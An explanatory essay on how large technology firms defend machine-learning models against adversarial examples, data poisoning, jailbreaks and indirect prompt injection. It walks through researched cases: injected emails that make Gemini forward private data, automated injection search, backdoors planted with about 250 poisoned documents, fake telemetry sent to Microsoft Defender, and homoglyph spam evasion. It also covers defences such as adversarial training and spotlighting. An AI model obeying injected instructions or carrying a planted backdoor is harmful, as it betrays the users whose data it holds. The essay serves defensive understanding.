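# How large technology firms defend their AI models against adversarial manipulation

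## What manipulating a model means, and who tries it on large platforms

Adversarial manipulation is the deliberate shaping of a machine-learning model's inputs or training data so that the model behaves as an attacker wants. Large technology firms such as Google, Meta and Microsoft face it wherever their models handle material from strangers. Many of these models sort things, such as spam filters that keep junk email out of the inbox and malware detectors that block harmful files. Others are assistants built on large language models, which produce text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. These assistants can read a user's email, browse the web and, increasingly, send messages or make payments for the user. Almost anyone can send something to either kind of model, an attempt usually costs very little, and an attacker who fails can try again a minute later.

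### The four main attacks

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often slightly, so that a model produces the wrong output. Spam is a familiar case. A spam filter learns which words, links and senders tend to go with junk mail and combines this evidence into a score. The spammer misspells the words that count most heavily and adds harmless sentences. This lowers the score below the level at which the filter acts, but the recipient can still read the advertisement for fake pills.

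Data poisoning happens earlier, during training. The attacker plants material in the training data to change what the trained model does. Suppose a mail provider trains its filter partly on users' clicks of the "not spam" button. A spammer with thousands of accounts can send junk to all of them and click that button each time, and the next version of the filter may learn to let the junk through.

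The other two attacks target language models. In a jailbreak, the user writes a prompt that gets the model to produce something its safeguards forbid, for instance by presenting a request for dangerous instructions as a scene in a novel. In an indirect prompt injection, someone else attacks the user by hiding instructions in content that the model reads for the user, such as an email or a web page.

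*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Gemini's developer, Google DeepMind, describes how an attacker could manipulate the model through email. A user regularly asks Gemini to summarise and categorise unread emails. An attacker who knows this sends the user an email containing an instruction meant for Gemini. Gemini retrieves that email along with the others, and if the injection works, it forwards the user's private emails to the attacker. The attacker has to write the instruction without knowing what the private emails contain or how the user will phrase the request. Shi and colleagues are most concerned about injections that work across many inboxes despite this, because an attacker can then target many people with the same text and little effort.

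The same researchers distinguish safety from security, terms that most people use interchangeably. Safety means keeping a model's outputs in line with its developer's values and free of harmful content, and it usually involves no outside adversary. Security means protecting the model from malicious manipulation. In their comparison to a battery, safety concerns how often the battery fails, while security concerns how easily someone can make it fail from a distance. A model can be safe but insecure. For example, a model that never produces a hateful sentence may still forward an inbox to a thief, because forwarding an email is inoffensive in itself. The distinction also changes what a firm has to measure, since good behaviour under normal conditions reveals little about the worst a determined attacker can make a model do.

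### Why no complete fix is known

Models can be manipulated partly because of how they learn. Training adjusts a large set of numbers in a modern spam filter until it correctly classifies nearly all of the messages that people have labelled, so nobody writes down the rule it follows. The result is a boundary through the space of all possible messages, with junk on one side and legitimate mail on the other. The labelled examples determine the boundary only near them, and possible messages vastly outnumber any training set, so the boundary is wrong in some places.

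Ordinary senders rarely run into these errors, but an attacker can search for them by repeatedly changing a message, checking whether it gets through, and keeping the changes that helped. An attacker who has a copy of the model can search faster by computing its gradient, which shows how much a small change to each part of the input would move the score. Adversarial training, in which a model is trained on attacks paired with the correct response, fixes errors that defenders already know about, but it cannot cover every possible attack because nobody can list them all. Shi and colleagues say the academic consensus is that training alone cannot fully solve the problem, and they note that formal guarantees of worst-case behaviour exist only for small models in toy settings.

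A second weakness of language models is that they can't reliably separate instructions from data. Databases have a similar problem, called SQL injection (SQL is the standard language for querying databases), in which an attacker types a database command into a field on a web page and a badly built site executes it. Programmers can prevent this with a "parameterised query", which keeps the command apart from the visitor's data so that the database never interprets the data as a command. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C for the United Kingdom's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that this kind of fix can't be applied to language models. The developer's instructions, the user's request and the attacker's email all reach the model as one run of text, which it uses to predict the next token (a word or part of one). In his example,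 a recruiter uses a model to score CVs, and a candidate hides a line of text telling it to approve the application. Developers can label the CV as data, or train the model to give priority to the recruiter's instructions. He thinks both measures help, but because the model has no inherent distinction between instructions and data, prompt injection may never be "totally mitigated".

This argument applies to current models and is not a proof. Somebody may yet build a language model that keeps instructions and data apart, but ordinary progress does not seem to be leading to one. Shi and colleagues found that models which follow instructions better are in some cases easier to attack, presumably because they also follow the attacker's instructions better. Gavish (2026), a member of Google's security staff, writes in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*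 that indirect prompt injection is not the kind of problem "you 'solve' and move on". Ordinary software outside the model can provide firmer guarantees by blocking certain actions whatever the model outputs. This limits the damage but does not make the model harder to fool.

### Who the attackers are

Since some attacks will get through, it matters who the attackers are, what they stand to gain and how much they can spend.

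Mass spammers and fraudsters earn very little per message and depend on volume, so they can spend almost nothing on each attempt. A trick that takes an expert hours per email is useless to them. Some have begun to target AI assistants that can make payments. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026) reports that researchers at the security firm Forcepoint found a web page with a complete PayPal transaction embedded in it, with step-by-step instructions for any AI agent able to make payments.

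Curious users jailbreak chatbots for fun or to see whether they can. They aren't trying to make money, and it mostly takes up their spare time. A similar group wants a small advantage but would never call themselves attackers. Search Engine Journal's *Prompt Injections Just Proved Something SEO Has Known For 25 Years* collects several cases from 2025 and 2026: academics who hid requests for a favourable review in their manuscripts, 31 companies that planted instructions behind "Summarize with AI" buttons, and a man in Connecticut who was sanctioned for putting a message to AI models in a court filing, in tiny white type.

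Professional criminals can put more effort into attacks because they can sell what they obtain. ITPro's *Google says hacker groups are using Gemini to augment attacks* describes sellers who jailbreak public models and pass them off as purpose-built hacking tools. Their product depends on a working jailbreak, so finding one is worth days of effort to them.

States are the attackers with the most money and patience. Google's threat analysts found groups from North Korea, Iran, China and Russia using language models to research targets and write phishing messages (emails that trick people into giving up passwords or money). However, iAfrica's *Google Warns of Rising AI Use by State-Backed Hackers in Late 2025* reports that the analysts saw no state-backed hacking group directly attacking the leading models in the last quarter of 2025. This is only mildly reassuring, because states are also the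 attackers best able to avoid detection.

### Real attackers mostly use cheap tricks

Academic research on adversarial examples has concentrated on the mathematical search described above, in which the attacker follows the gradient. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022), a paper by academics and industry practitioners, argues that people who attack deployed systems rarely use this method. The researchers searched a public database of AI incidents and found none caused by adversarial examples of this kind. They then examined data from a security company whose deep-learning detector looks for phishing websites. In July 2022, the detector was unsure about some 9,000 pages, the great majority of which looked unlike anything in its training data. Among a small subset of the others, the researchers found evasion techniques that have been familiar for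 decades and still worked.

The sample contains only pages about which the detector was uncertain, so it would miss a really good attack, which would leave the detector confident and wrong. On whether real attackers compute gradients, the researchers write that they "cannot prove it (yet)". Still, attackers seem to have little incentive to do so. In a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a detector, the teams in first and third place relied only on their knowledge of the field. On a real platform, the attacker also has to beat a whole system, of which the model is one part. Facebook's spam detector, as Apruzzese and colleagues describe it, has four layers. The upper layers, which do not necessarily use machine learning, can stop most attacks, and deep learning is most useful in the last layer, which few events reach. An input optimised against that final model may therefore never reach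 it.

### How common the attacks are now

The 2022 paper predates the spread of assistants that read the web, but later findings from web pages fit it rather well. In April 2026 Google published a search for indirect prompt injections in Common Crawl, a public archive that takes monthly snapshots of two to three billion web pages. Its analysts searched for well-known phrases, but most of the matches were articles about prompt injection. To filter these out, they used Gemini to assess whether each suspicious passage belonged to the text around it, then checked the results by hand. The remaining cases were largely pranks, guidance for AI summaries, attempts to make assistants recommend a business, and attempts to keep AI agents away. A small number aimed at stealing data, and some tried to get an assistant to delete the files on its user's computer. Google judged nearly all of it unsophisticated.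 Malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google gave no absolute count, so the total may still be very small.

For *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and Pellegrino (2026) searched 1.2 billion addresses from the October 2025 edition of the same archive. They confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages in every million. The site's own operator had put the text there in four cases out of five. Material from two other search services brought the total to 15,387 injections. Just 54 templates accounted for 95% of these, so most of the people responsible were reusing a stock phrase. The main targets were crawlers and scrapers, the programs that collect web content automatically. Only 13 injections tried to extract secrets or a system's hidden instructions.

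The team also ran 5,200 trials on 13 models to see whether such text has any effect. Compliance peaked at 8%, for smaller models that received the page as plain text, and fell to between 0.2% and 1.1% when the page kept its structure. These figures cover the crude injections that people have already planted, so they are weak evidence of how the models would fare against someone who tests an attack on them first and improves it.

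Both searches started from known phrases, so they miss anything worded unusually, and neither covers private email, where an attacker targeting one particular person would go. Injections appear to be more common in texts whose authors stand to gain from a model's verdict. Search Engine Journal cites a May 2026 study of 196,682 résumés in which roughly 1% contained hidden injections. That is over a thousand times the rate on web pages, though the comparison is rough because the methods differ. Security specialists rank the threat by the harm it could do rather than by its record so far. Coker (2026), in *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, reports that OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, again ranks prompt injection as the top risk for applications built on language models. Google expects attempts to become more frequent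 and more sophisticated, because assistants are becoming more valuable targets and AI tools make attacks cheaper to mount.

### The path of a message through the defences

A platform can defend against a malicious email at several points. Before the email arrives, Google trains its models on large volumes of data and on known attacks. Gmail's general filters then screen the email; Google says they block more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware. Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) describes further steps that apply if the email gets through and its recipient asks Gemini to summarize the inbox. Separate detection models scan the retrieved emails for malicious instructions and discard what they detect. Google surrounds the remaining text with reminders to carry out the user's task and ignore any orders in the content. If Gemini follows the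 injected instructions anyway, other software removes suspicious links from its answer, and certain risky actions, such as deleting calendar events, require the user's confirmation. Security teams also attack the system themselves, collect reports from outside researchers and use what they learn to update the training data and the detection models.

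## Training on large volumes of data and on known attacks

A firm can start defending a model during training. Large platforms have far more data than anyone else, but how much this protects their models depends on the kind of data. Ordinary examples, such as web pages and legitimate emails, mostly make a model better at its normal job. Training on the real attacks that constantly arrive in the platform's own traffic keeps the model up to date with what attackers are doing. The firm can also generate its own attacks, to train the model on tricks that nobody has sent yet.

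### More ordinary data and larger models

In principle, a larger training set should leave fewer gaps in a spam filter's boundary for an attacker to find. Research on image recognition partly supports this. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) cites several studies in which image classifiers became harder to fool when trained on more unlabelled images or made deeper or wider. However, the gains were expensive. In *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023) varied model size, the use of synthetic data and other settings in adversarial training, and found that robustness did not grow in proportion to model size.

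Howe and colleagues then looked for a similar trend in language models. They used Pythia, a family of open models all trained on the same roughly 300 billion tokens, so differences between them come from size, not data. The researchers turned models with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) into classifiers, using 20,000 labelled examples for each task. They then ran an automated search for a short string of tokens that would change the classifier's output when added to the end of a text.

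The results depended on the task. When the models judged whether film reviews were positive, the attack succeeded against the smallest one almost every time and against the largest less than 20% of the time. On spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one about fifty times smaller. When the task was to compare the lengths of two words, size made no difference. The researchers also tested Qwen2.5, a family from the Chinese firm Alibaba trained on 18 trillion tokens, sixty times as many as Pythia. Size mattered even less in that family. They suspect that the larger training set is part of the reason, but the two families differ in too many other ways for the comparison to isolate the effect of data.

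Larger models do take more computation to break with some attacks. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) measures how much computation an attacker needs before jailbreaks work on half of a set of forbidden requests. With a gradient-based search, the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 took twenty times as much computation to break as the half-billion-parameter version. Much of that increase comes from running a model with fourteen times as many parameters. With templates, which wrap the request in a stock disguise such as role play, the larger model took only 2.8 times as much computation, and ten tries were still enough to break it on 94% of requests, compared with 99% for the smaller one. Most real attackers use simple tricks rather than computing gradients, so size seems to help least against the most common attacks.

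Further training can even make a model easier to break. Ehghaghi and colleagues also tested Tulu 3, an open model whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. After the stage that taught the model to imitate good answers, templates worked on 50% of requests within ten tries. After two more stages, they worked on 90%. They worked on every request with the raw model, before any of these stages, so the training as a whole still helped a little. But a firm that tests only its final model would not notice that an earlier version was much harder to break.

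General capability doesn't seem to give much protection against indirect prompt injection either. Shi and colleagues have run their attacks on successive versions of Gemini since early 2024. The models became much more capable over that time, but their robustness didn't improve to a similar degree, and some of the more capable ones were easier to attack. The researchers also warn that a weak model may resist an injection only because it can't follow instructions well enough to carry it out, which shouldn't count as security.

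Comparisons between firms suggest the same. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public contest in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to manipulate 13 models. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and was only weakly related to capability. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models as agents that type commands into a computer. With each attack run once, success rates ranged from 3.2% to 41.9% across the models. Attacks succeeded slightly less often on models that scored higher on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, but with only 19 models the correlation of -0.28 could easily be chance.

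### Learning from attacks in live traffic

A platform's traffic contains examples of current attacks, which ordinary data mostly lacks. Users report a suspicious message, or security software detects a program behaving badly. Analysts or automated systems label it as an attack, and engineers add it to the training data. The next version of the model then catches similar attacks, and the attackers' next attempts supply new examples. A firm with hundreds of millions of users can use an attack on a few of them to protect the rest.

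The loop has to run quickly. Malware News (2018), which reposted an article by Microsoft, reports that malware attacks on Microsoft's customers in a single day involved 1.7 million distinct malicious files that nobody had seen before, and that 60% of the campaigns were over within an hour. A system that waited for an analyst to examine each file would usually be too late.

A model also has to generalise from old attacks to new ones. Microsoft describes a campaign that spread Emotet, a well-known family of malware, in February 2018. It began at 12:46 a.m. with a customer in North Carolina and reached more than a thousand potential victims within half an hour. Microsoft's antivirus software, Windows Defender, blocked it on all of their machines, including the first. The models could not have learned from this campaign before it reached its first target, so they must have recognised it from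 what they had already learned. However, Microsoft chose to publicise this case, and we can't infer from one success how many other campaigns got through.

Traffic is also useful because attackers leave traces while they experiment. In *Protecting the Protector*, a talk at the Black Hat security conference, Microsoft's Parikh, Stewart and Treit (2018) explained how the company protects Defender's own models. A model that runs on the customer's computer works without an internet connection, but an attacker can install it too and quietly test thousands of variations of a malicious file until one gets past. If the model runs on Microsoft's servers, the attacker has to send each variation to Microsoft, so there is, in the speakers' words, "no private brute forcing". Defender's servers were handling about 2.3 billion queries a day at the time.

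Attackers can manipulate a system that learns from its users by sending it false data. Spammers do this when they click "not spam" from thousands of accounts, and Defender's team faced a more elaborate attempt. According to the talk's abstract, which InfoconDB (2018) lists under the same title, attackers sent Microsoft fake telemetry, the reports that Windows computers send about the files they encounter, to teach its models that certain malware was harmless.

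One part of the attack involved the digital certificates that software publishers use to sign their programs. A program looks less suspicious if its certificate has a good reputation. The attackers generated synthetic traffic to build such a reputation quickly, presumably so that they could later sign malware with the certificate. Microsoft first noticed that its models were failing to classify an unusually large share of traffic. The attack targeted Windows 8. When the team investigated, it also found smaller attacks and attacks with unsigned files.

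The attackers had correctly guessed some of the models' main features, including timing, the amount of traffic and the certificate. Microsoft's team responded by training complementary models that used additional features. Fake reports that looked right on the guessed features could still look wrong on the others, and the combination of models filtered them out of the training data. Parikh and colleagues don't say how much malware, if any, got through in the meantime.

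The rest of Defender's design applies the same idea. Its models use different features, learning algorithms and training data, and another model learns how to combine their verdicts. To test this, the team added ten classifiers that produced random verdicts. The share of malware detected fell only from 96.2% to 95.8%, and the false positive rate (the share of harmless files wrongly flagged) rose from 0.87% to 0.91%. Random noise is easier to withstand than an attacker who chooses wrong answers carefully, but the team also simulated an attacker who had compromised one of the real classifiers, and reports that the system withstood this at a false positive rate of 1%.

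Microsoft also checked incoming telemetry for anomalies before training on it and kept the proportion of each label fixed, which should prevent a flood of "harmless" reports from shifting the balance of the training data. Even without an attacker, live data can make a model look more accurate than it is. One of Defender's combined models appeared to detect 92% of malware, but some of its input features revealed the labels. When the team removed the features it knew were doing this, the measured detection rate dropped to 82%.

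### Whether volume dilutes poison

Earlier research on poisoning language models assumed that the attacker controls a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%. For a large model, that would be an impractical amount of text to plant. This assumption encouraged the hope that huge training sets make all this caution unnecessary, because a few hundred malicious documents should have little effect among billions of honest ones.

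Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested the assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The team came mainly from the UK AI Security Institute (a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI), the AI developer Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute (a British research centre). They tried to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger phrase. Here, the trigger was meant to make the model produce gibberish. Each poisoned document contained some ordinary text, then the trigger, then several hundred random tokens.

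The researchers trained models of four sizes from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. Each model received about 20 tokens of training text per parameter, a standard ratio for using computing power efficiently, so the largest learned from more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. They also trained the two smaller models on half and double the usual amount of text. For each combination of model size and data volume, they tested 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents, placed at random in the data, and repeated each run three times, for a total of 72 models.

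The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 on models of every size tested. The researchers measured success by perplexity, which is roughly how unpredictable a text is. An increase of 50 after the trigger means that the text is visibly degraded, and the increases here exceeded 200. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. If success depended on that percentage, an attacker who needed 250 documents for the smallest model would have needed more than 5,000 for the largest.

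The most likely explanation is that two effects roughly cancel out. Larger models train on more clean text, but they also need fewer examples to learn something, including something malicious. A larger training set also gives attackers more places to plant documents. Souly and colleagues therefore conclude that poisoning gets easier as models grow.

The researchers found the same pattern in smaller experiments with other behaviours. In one, they resumed training an existing Pythia model and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger, while varying the share of poisoned examples from 0.1% to 5%. In others, they poisoned fine-tuning, a shorter round of training that adapts a finished model, so that the model would answer harmful requests if the trigger was present. The number of poisoned examples still mattered most when they increased the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000.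 The poisoned models behaved normally without the trigger, so ordinary testing would probably miss the backdoor.

Developers put a model through several more stages of training before they release it. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether a backdoor from the initial training would survive those stages, so these results don't show that anyone can take over a commercial assistant with 250 web pages. They describe earlier findings on this question as inconclusive. In the German experiment, further training on clean text gradually weakened the backdoor, although the speed depended on how they had mixed in the poison. More clean data may therefore help if it comes after the poison.

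The behaviours were also very simple. Making an agent steal data in one specific situation might or might not take many more documents. An attacker would also have to get the documents past any filters the developer uses, and random gibberish is probably easier to spot than well-written text with a bad purpose. The largest model had 13 billion parameters, so applying the results to larger models is an extrapolation.

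I would not count on a large volume of clean data to dilute poisoned documents, and the researchers' argument for inspecting the data seems right. The attacker has to choose the poisoned documents first, and the defender can then examine both the data and the finished model. Microsoft's team took the same approach when it found and removed fake telemetry reports.

### Training on attacks made for the purpose

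A firm can train its model on real attacks only after someone has sent them. A new assistant has little history of attacks, and future attacks may be much more sophisticated than those already tried. To prepare earlier, a firm can attack its own model automatically and train it on the results. Shi and colleagues did this for Gemini 2.5, and their paper describes in unusual detail how well it worked.

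They first built a test of whether an attacker could steal private information. Each example contains a fictional conversation in which the user has revealed a detail such as a passport number. The user then asks Gemini to summarise an email or a calendar invitation that contains an injection. The attack succeeds only if Gemini calls a function that emails the information to the attacker or writes it into a calendar event that the attacker can see.

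The researchers automated the attacks in several ways. In an "actor-critic" attack, one model proposes injections and another suggests improvements, based on how close each one came to working. "Beam search" adds random tokens to an injection and keeps those that make success more likely. "Tree of Attacks with Pruning", or TAP, uses a model to write variations in ordinary language and discards the unpromising ones. All three need repeated access to Gemini to develop an injection. The researchers then tried the best injection once in each of 500 conversations that they had not used to develop it. A success rate of 99.8% therefore means that the same injection worked in almost every conversation. Developing a highly successful injection against Gemini 2.0 cost less than $10.

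To train Gemini 2.5, the team first generated conversations with a wide range of tools, topics and kinds of private information. Variety matters because a model that has only seen attacks on passport numbers in emails might not learn to protect anything else.

Next, the researchers ran the automated attacks on these conversations. TAP, beam search and the actor-critic attack each produce only a handful of successful injections, so the researchers gave these to another model as examples and had it write thousands more in different styles and for different situations.

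Training also required a correct response to each attack. To produce these responses, the researchers reran each conversation with a warning in the prompt (one of several add-on defences they tested separately) and kept the answers in which the attack failed. Another model then filtered these, keeping only answers that ignored the injection and still did what the user had asked. The second condition was needed because a model could resist every injection by refusing to read email at all. The researchers then fine-tuned Gemini on the attacks and correct responses, and added reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its own attempts and so needs no prepared answers.

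They left the calendar tool out of the training data to check whether Gemini's training generalized. For each type of attack, the table gives the success rate of the best injection when the target was a passport number. The injections were developed separately against each model.

| Attack | Email, Gemini 2.0 | Email, Gemini 2.5 | Calendar, Gemini 2.0 | Calendar, Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
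| TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
| Actor-critic | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Beam search | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

After adversarial training, attack success rates fell in every case, by an average of 47 percentage points. Beam search almost stopped working, even in the calendar scenario. Its strings of random tokens look nothing like normal text, which may make them easy for a model to learn to ignore. Injections in ordinary language remained much more effective, and TAP, the strongest attack, still succeeded 94.6% of the time with the calendar tool. The best TAP injection took 2,160 queries to develop against Gemini 2.5, compared with 4,320 against Gemini 2.0.

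The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of adversarial training, because Gemini 2.5 differs from Gemini 2.0 in many other ways. Shi and colleagues think Gemini 2.5's greater capability probably made the natural-language attacks more effective than they would otherwise have been. If so, the training helped more than the table suggests, but they don't report results for a version of Gemini 2.5 without adversarial training.

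The researchers also tried 1,799 prompts containing injections they had developed against Gemini 2.0, using five tools absent from the adversarial training. These attacks succeeded 92% of the time on the old model and only 18% on the new one. The researchers write that if they had relied on this test alone, they would have wrongly concluded that Gemini 2.5 was more robust than it is.

Shi and colleagues found that adversarial training did not make Gemini noticeably less useful, although a loss of usefulness is the usual objection to the method. The trained model matched other top models on LMArena, a public leaderboard where people vote for the better of two answers. This is good evidence of general quality, but weaker evidence on whether Gemini has become too suspicious of harmless instructions in documents, because few of those voters would have been checking for that.

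It is harder to judge how far the protection extends to unfamiliar attacks. The calendar tool was new to Gemini 2.5, but the model had already been trained on examples from TAP, beam search and the actor-critic attack. Shi and colleagues say that any protection against other kinds of attack is "unquantifiable".

Experiments by Howe and colleagues suggest where the protection gained from training on known attacks might end. They trained classifiers in rounds, attacking the current version in each round and adding 200 successful or attempted attacks to the training data. On several tasks, the attack success rate fell from above 90% to below 20% within five rounds. Larger models needed fewer rounds than small ones, but more computation overall. All the training attacks put the adversarial string at the end of the text. When the researchers moved it to 90% of the way through, larger models kept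 most of their protection and smaller ones kept less. When they moved it to the beginning, no model could reliably resist it.

Howe and colleagues also compared how much computation attackers and defenders need. At every model size they tested, when a defender doubled the computation used for adversarial training, the attacker needed more computation to keep the same success rate, but less than twice as much. The attacker's advantage was smaller for larger models. If that trend continues, defence could eventually require less computation than attack, but none of the models they trained had reached that point.

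Human attackers provide another check on a model's defences, because they aren't limited to the algorithms that a developer trained against. In the contest that Dziemian and colleagues ran, Gemini 2.5 Pro was the easiest of the 13 models to manipulate. This result isn't directly comparable with Shi and colleagues' figures, because those are for the smaller Flash version and the contest gave participants more information than most real attackers would have. Google DeepMind's *Advancing Gemini's security safeguards* (2025) calls Gemini 2.5 the company's "most secure model family to date". The contest result is compatible with that claim, which compares Gemini 2.5 only with Google's earlier models, but it would weaken a claim that Gemini was more secure than other firms' models. The article says the aim is to make attacks harder and more expensive. Google now trains its models on newly discovered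 attacks, so the gaps that people found in 2025 may have closed since, though attackers will have been looking for others.

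## Cleaning and marking inputs before the model reads them

Adversarial training leaves gaps, and closing each one requires retraining the model. It is usually quicker to change the ordinary software that handles an email or picture before the model receives it. This software can undo the disguise on an attack, encode text so that the disguise matters less, or mark text from strangers so that a language model is more likely to treat it as data rather than instructions.

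### Reducing many disguises to one form

A spam filter trained to flag the word "pills" may miss it when the spelling is disguised. Google (2023) names three tricks used against its text classifiers: look-alike characters, invisible characters, and keyword stuffing, which pads a message with misleading words. If each of the five letters in "pills" has four look-alikes, the word can be written in 5⁵, or 3,125, ways, even without invisible characters. Engineers can convert all these variants to one spelling instead of training the filter on each one.

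Suppose a message disguises the word "Pills" from a filter by using a wide capital P from East Asian typesetting, a digit 1 in place of the i, an invisible character between the two l's, and a Cyrillic letter that looks exactly like an s. Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, includes a procedure called normalisation that replaces certain variants of a character with its basic form. Normalisation turns the wide P into an ordinary one. It doesn't change the Cyrillic letter, which belongs to another alphabet, so the filter uses a table of look-alikes to replace it with a Latin s. The filter then deletes the invisible character and changes the capital to lower case, which gives "p1lls". The digit could stand for an i or an l, so the filter tries both and keeps "pills" because it is a word.

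Each of these steps can damage legitimate text. Normalisation can turn "10²" into "102". Removing invisible characters can damage text in Persian and several Indian scripts, which use some of them to control how letters join, and can break many emoji. The Russian word for litter, "сор", looks the same as the English "cop", so a filter that replaced every look-alike letter would corrupt ordinary Russian text. Engineers can limit replacement to words that mix alphabets, but this would still alter some legitimate words, such as the Japanese for "T-shirt", which begins with a Latin T.

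A mail provider can avoid most of this damage by giving the cleaned copy only to the filter and delivering the original message. It should also tell the filter what it changed, because few honest senders put a Cyrillic letter in the middle of an English word, so finding one is evidence of spam. Normalisation doesn't stop keyword stuffing, since the padding consists of correctly spelled words.

Platforms use perceptual hashes for pictures. An ordinary hash is a short fingerprint of a file that changes completely if a single pixel changes, so a spammer can defeat it by saving the picture again at a different quality. A perceptual hash depends on roughly what the picture looks like. One simple version shrinks the picture to a grey grid nine cells wide and eight high, then records whether each cell is brighter than its neighbour to the right. Eight comparisons in each of eight rows give a 64-bit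 fingerprint. Resaving the picture flips only a few bits, while two unrelated pictures typically differ in about half.

The platform compares the fingerprint with those of known forbidden images and declares a match if, say, no more than ten bits differ. Microsoft's PhotoDNA, which many platforms use to find known images of child abuse, works similarly but uses a more elaborate fingerprint. A looser threshold catches copies that have been altered more, but it also flags more innocent pictures. New forbidden images pass because nobody has listed them yet. An attacker who can study the hash may also be able to alter a forbidden picture until it stops matching, or make a harmless picture match. A person should therefore review a match before the platform acts against an account.

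### An encoder that tolerates misspelling

Tables of look-alikes are never complete, and Google has found a way to make its spam filter less dependent on them. A classifier works with numbers, so software must first convert the text. Many systems split words into pieces from a fixed vocabulary of perhaps 32,000 and look up the numbers for each piece. A common word such as "pills" may be a single piece, but "p1lls" may break into several that rarely appeared together in the filter's training data.

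*RETVec* (Bursztein, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes a Google encoder that has no vocabulary. It takes up to 16 characters of each word and writes each character's Unicode number as 24 binary digits, which makes 384 digits per word. A small neural network with about 230,000 parameters then compresses these digits into 256 numbers that represent the word.

The network learned from misspelt examples where to place each word. The team collected 88.8 million distinct words from 157 languages, added 8.88 million random strings, and made 20 versions of each, 16 of them with random errors such as missing, extra, substituted or swapped characters. Every training batch contained two versions of the same word, and training moved these closer together while moving different words apart. As a result, "p1lls" should land near "pills", and a classifier can treat the two alike without any rule about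 the digit 1. According to the project's own description, quoted in The Hacker News' *Defense Against Spam and Malicious Emails* (2023), the training also covers look-alike characters and "LEET substitution", which means writing digits for letters.

Google reports that putting RETVec into Gmail's spam classifier improved the spam detection rate by 38%, cut false positives by 19.4%, and reduced the model's use of TPUs, Google's machine-learning chips, by 83%. The 38% is the reduction in missed spam. In a test on internal data, Bursztein and colleagues held the false positive rate at 0.80% and found that the share of spam caught rose by about 0.51 percentage points, which implies that the old model missed about 1.3% of spam and the new one about 0.8%. This is still a valuable improvement for a service of Gmail's size, especially as the new model uses less computing power, but all of these figures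 come from Google and nobody outside can check them against Gmail's traffic.

The researchers compared RETVec with other encoders on public data. They trained a small classifier to sort news articles by topic, then attacked it with three programs that search for spelling changes that alter its output. On average, the attacks succeeded on 44.8% of articles with RETVec and 71.3% with SentencePiece, a widely used encoder that splits words into pieces. When the researchers left out RETVec's small network and used the 384 binary digits directly, the attacks succeeded 45.6% of the time. So nearly all of the protection against deliberate attacks came from the character encoding, although the network did help with random typos. Even with RETVec, an attacker who can keep testing spellings against the classifier will often succeed.

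RETVec doesn't yet help with assistants such as Gemini. A language model has to choose each token it writes from a vocabulary, and RETVec has none. The team briefly tried ways around this, but the results were inconclusive.

### Marking text from strangers

A better encoder wouldn't stop most prompt injections, because they can be spelled correctly. A request to transfer fifty dollars is harmless when the user types it and an attack when it arrives in a stranger's email. To tell the two apart, the assistant needs to identify the source of the request, but it receives everything as one run of text.

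*Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (Hines, Lopez and colleagues, 2024), a Microsoft paper, proposed altering untrusted text to mark its origin and explaining the alteration in the model's instructions. It tested three versions. "Delimiting" puts a symbol before and after the text. "Datamarking" replaces every space in the text with a marker, so "read this email" becomes "read^this^email". "Encoding" converts the whole text to base64, a standard way of writing data as letters, digits and a few symbols, which a capable model can decode as it works.

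The researchers tested these defences on 1,000 artificial documents, each containing an instruction to reply with only a particular keyword. They used three OpenAI models, the newest from June 2023. Without the defences, the attack worked on GPT-3.5 Turbo for roughly 50% to 60% of documents. Telling the model to ignore instructions in the document made almost no difference, and delimiters cut the success rate by about half. Datamarking reduced it to 3.1% for summarising the document and 8% for answering questions about it, and encoding reduced it to 0% and 1.8% respectively. Datamarking did not lower GPT-3.5 Turbo's scores on four standard language tests, but base64 encoding lowered them badly because the model made decoding mistakes. Base64 did not lower GPT-4's scores on most of the tests.

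These results were impressive for a change that requires no retraining, but the test was easy. All the attacks were variations on one simple instruction, and the test counted an attack as successful only if it took over the answer completely. If a model wrote a proper summary and then added the keyword, the test counted it as resisting the attack. But an attacker who wants an email forwarded can succeed even if the user also gets a summary. Hines and colleagues say that a looser measure of success showed the same trends.

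The researchers also considered attackers who know about the defence. Anyone who learns which symbols mark the end of the document can write those symbols into an email and follow them with instructions that appear to come from outside it, so the researchers advise against delimiters. For datamarking, they suggest using a new random marker for every request. An attacker has one chance in Nᵏ of guessing a marker of k symbols chosen from N possible ones, or about one in 24 million for five symbols chosen from thirty. But this calculation only covers forging the marker, which an attacker doesn't need to do if the model sometimes obeys text marked as untrusted.

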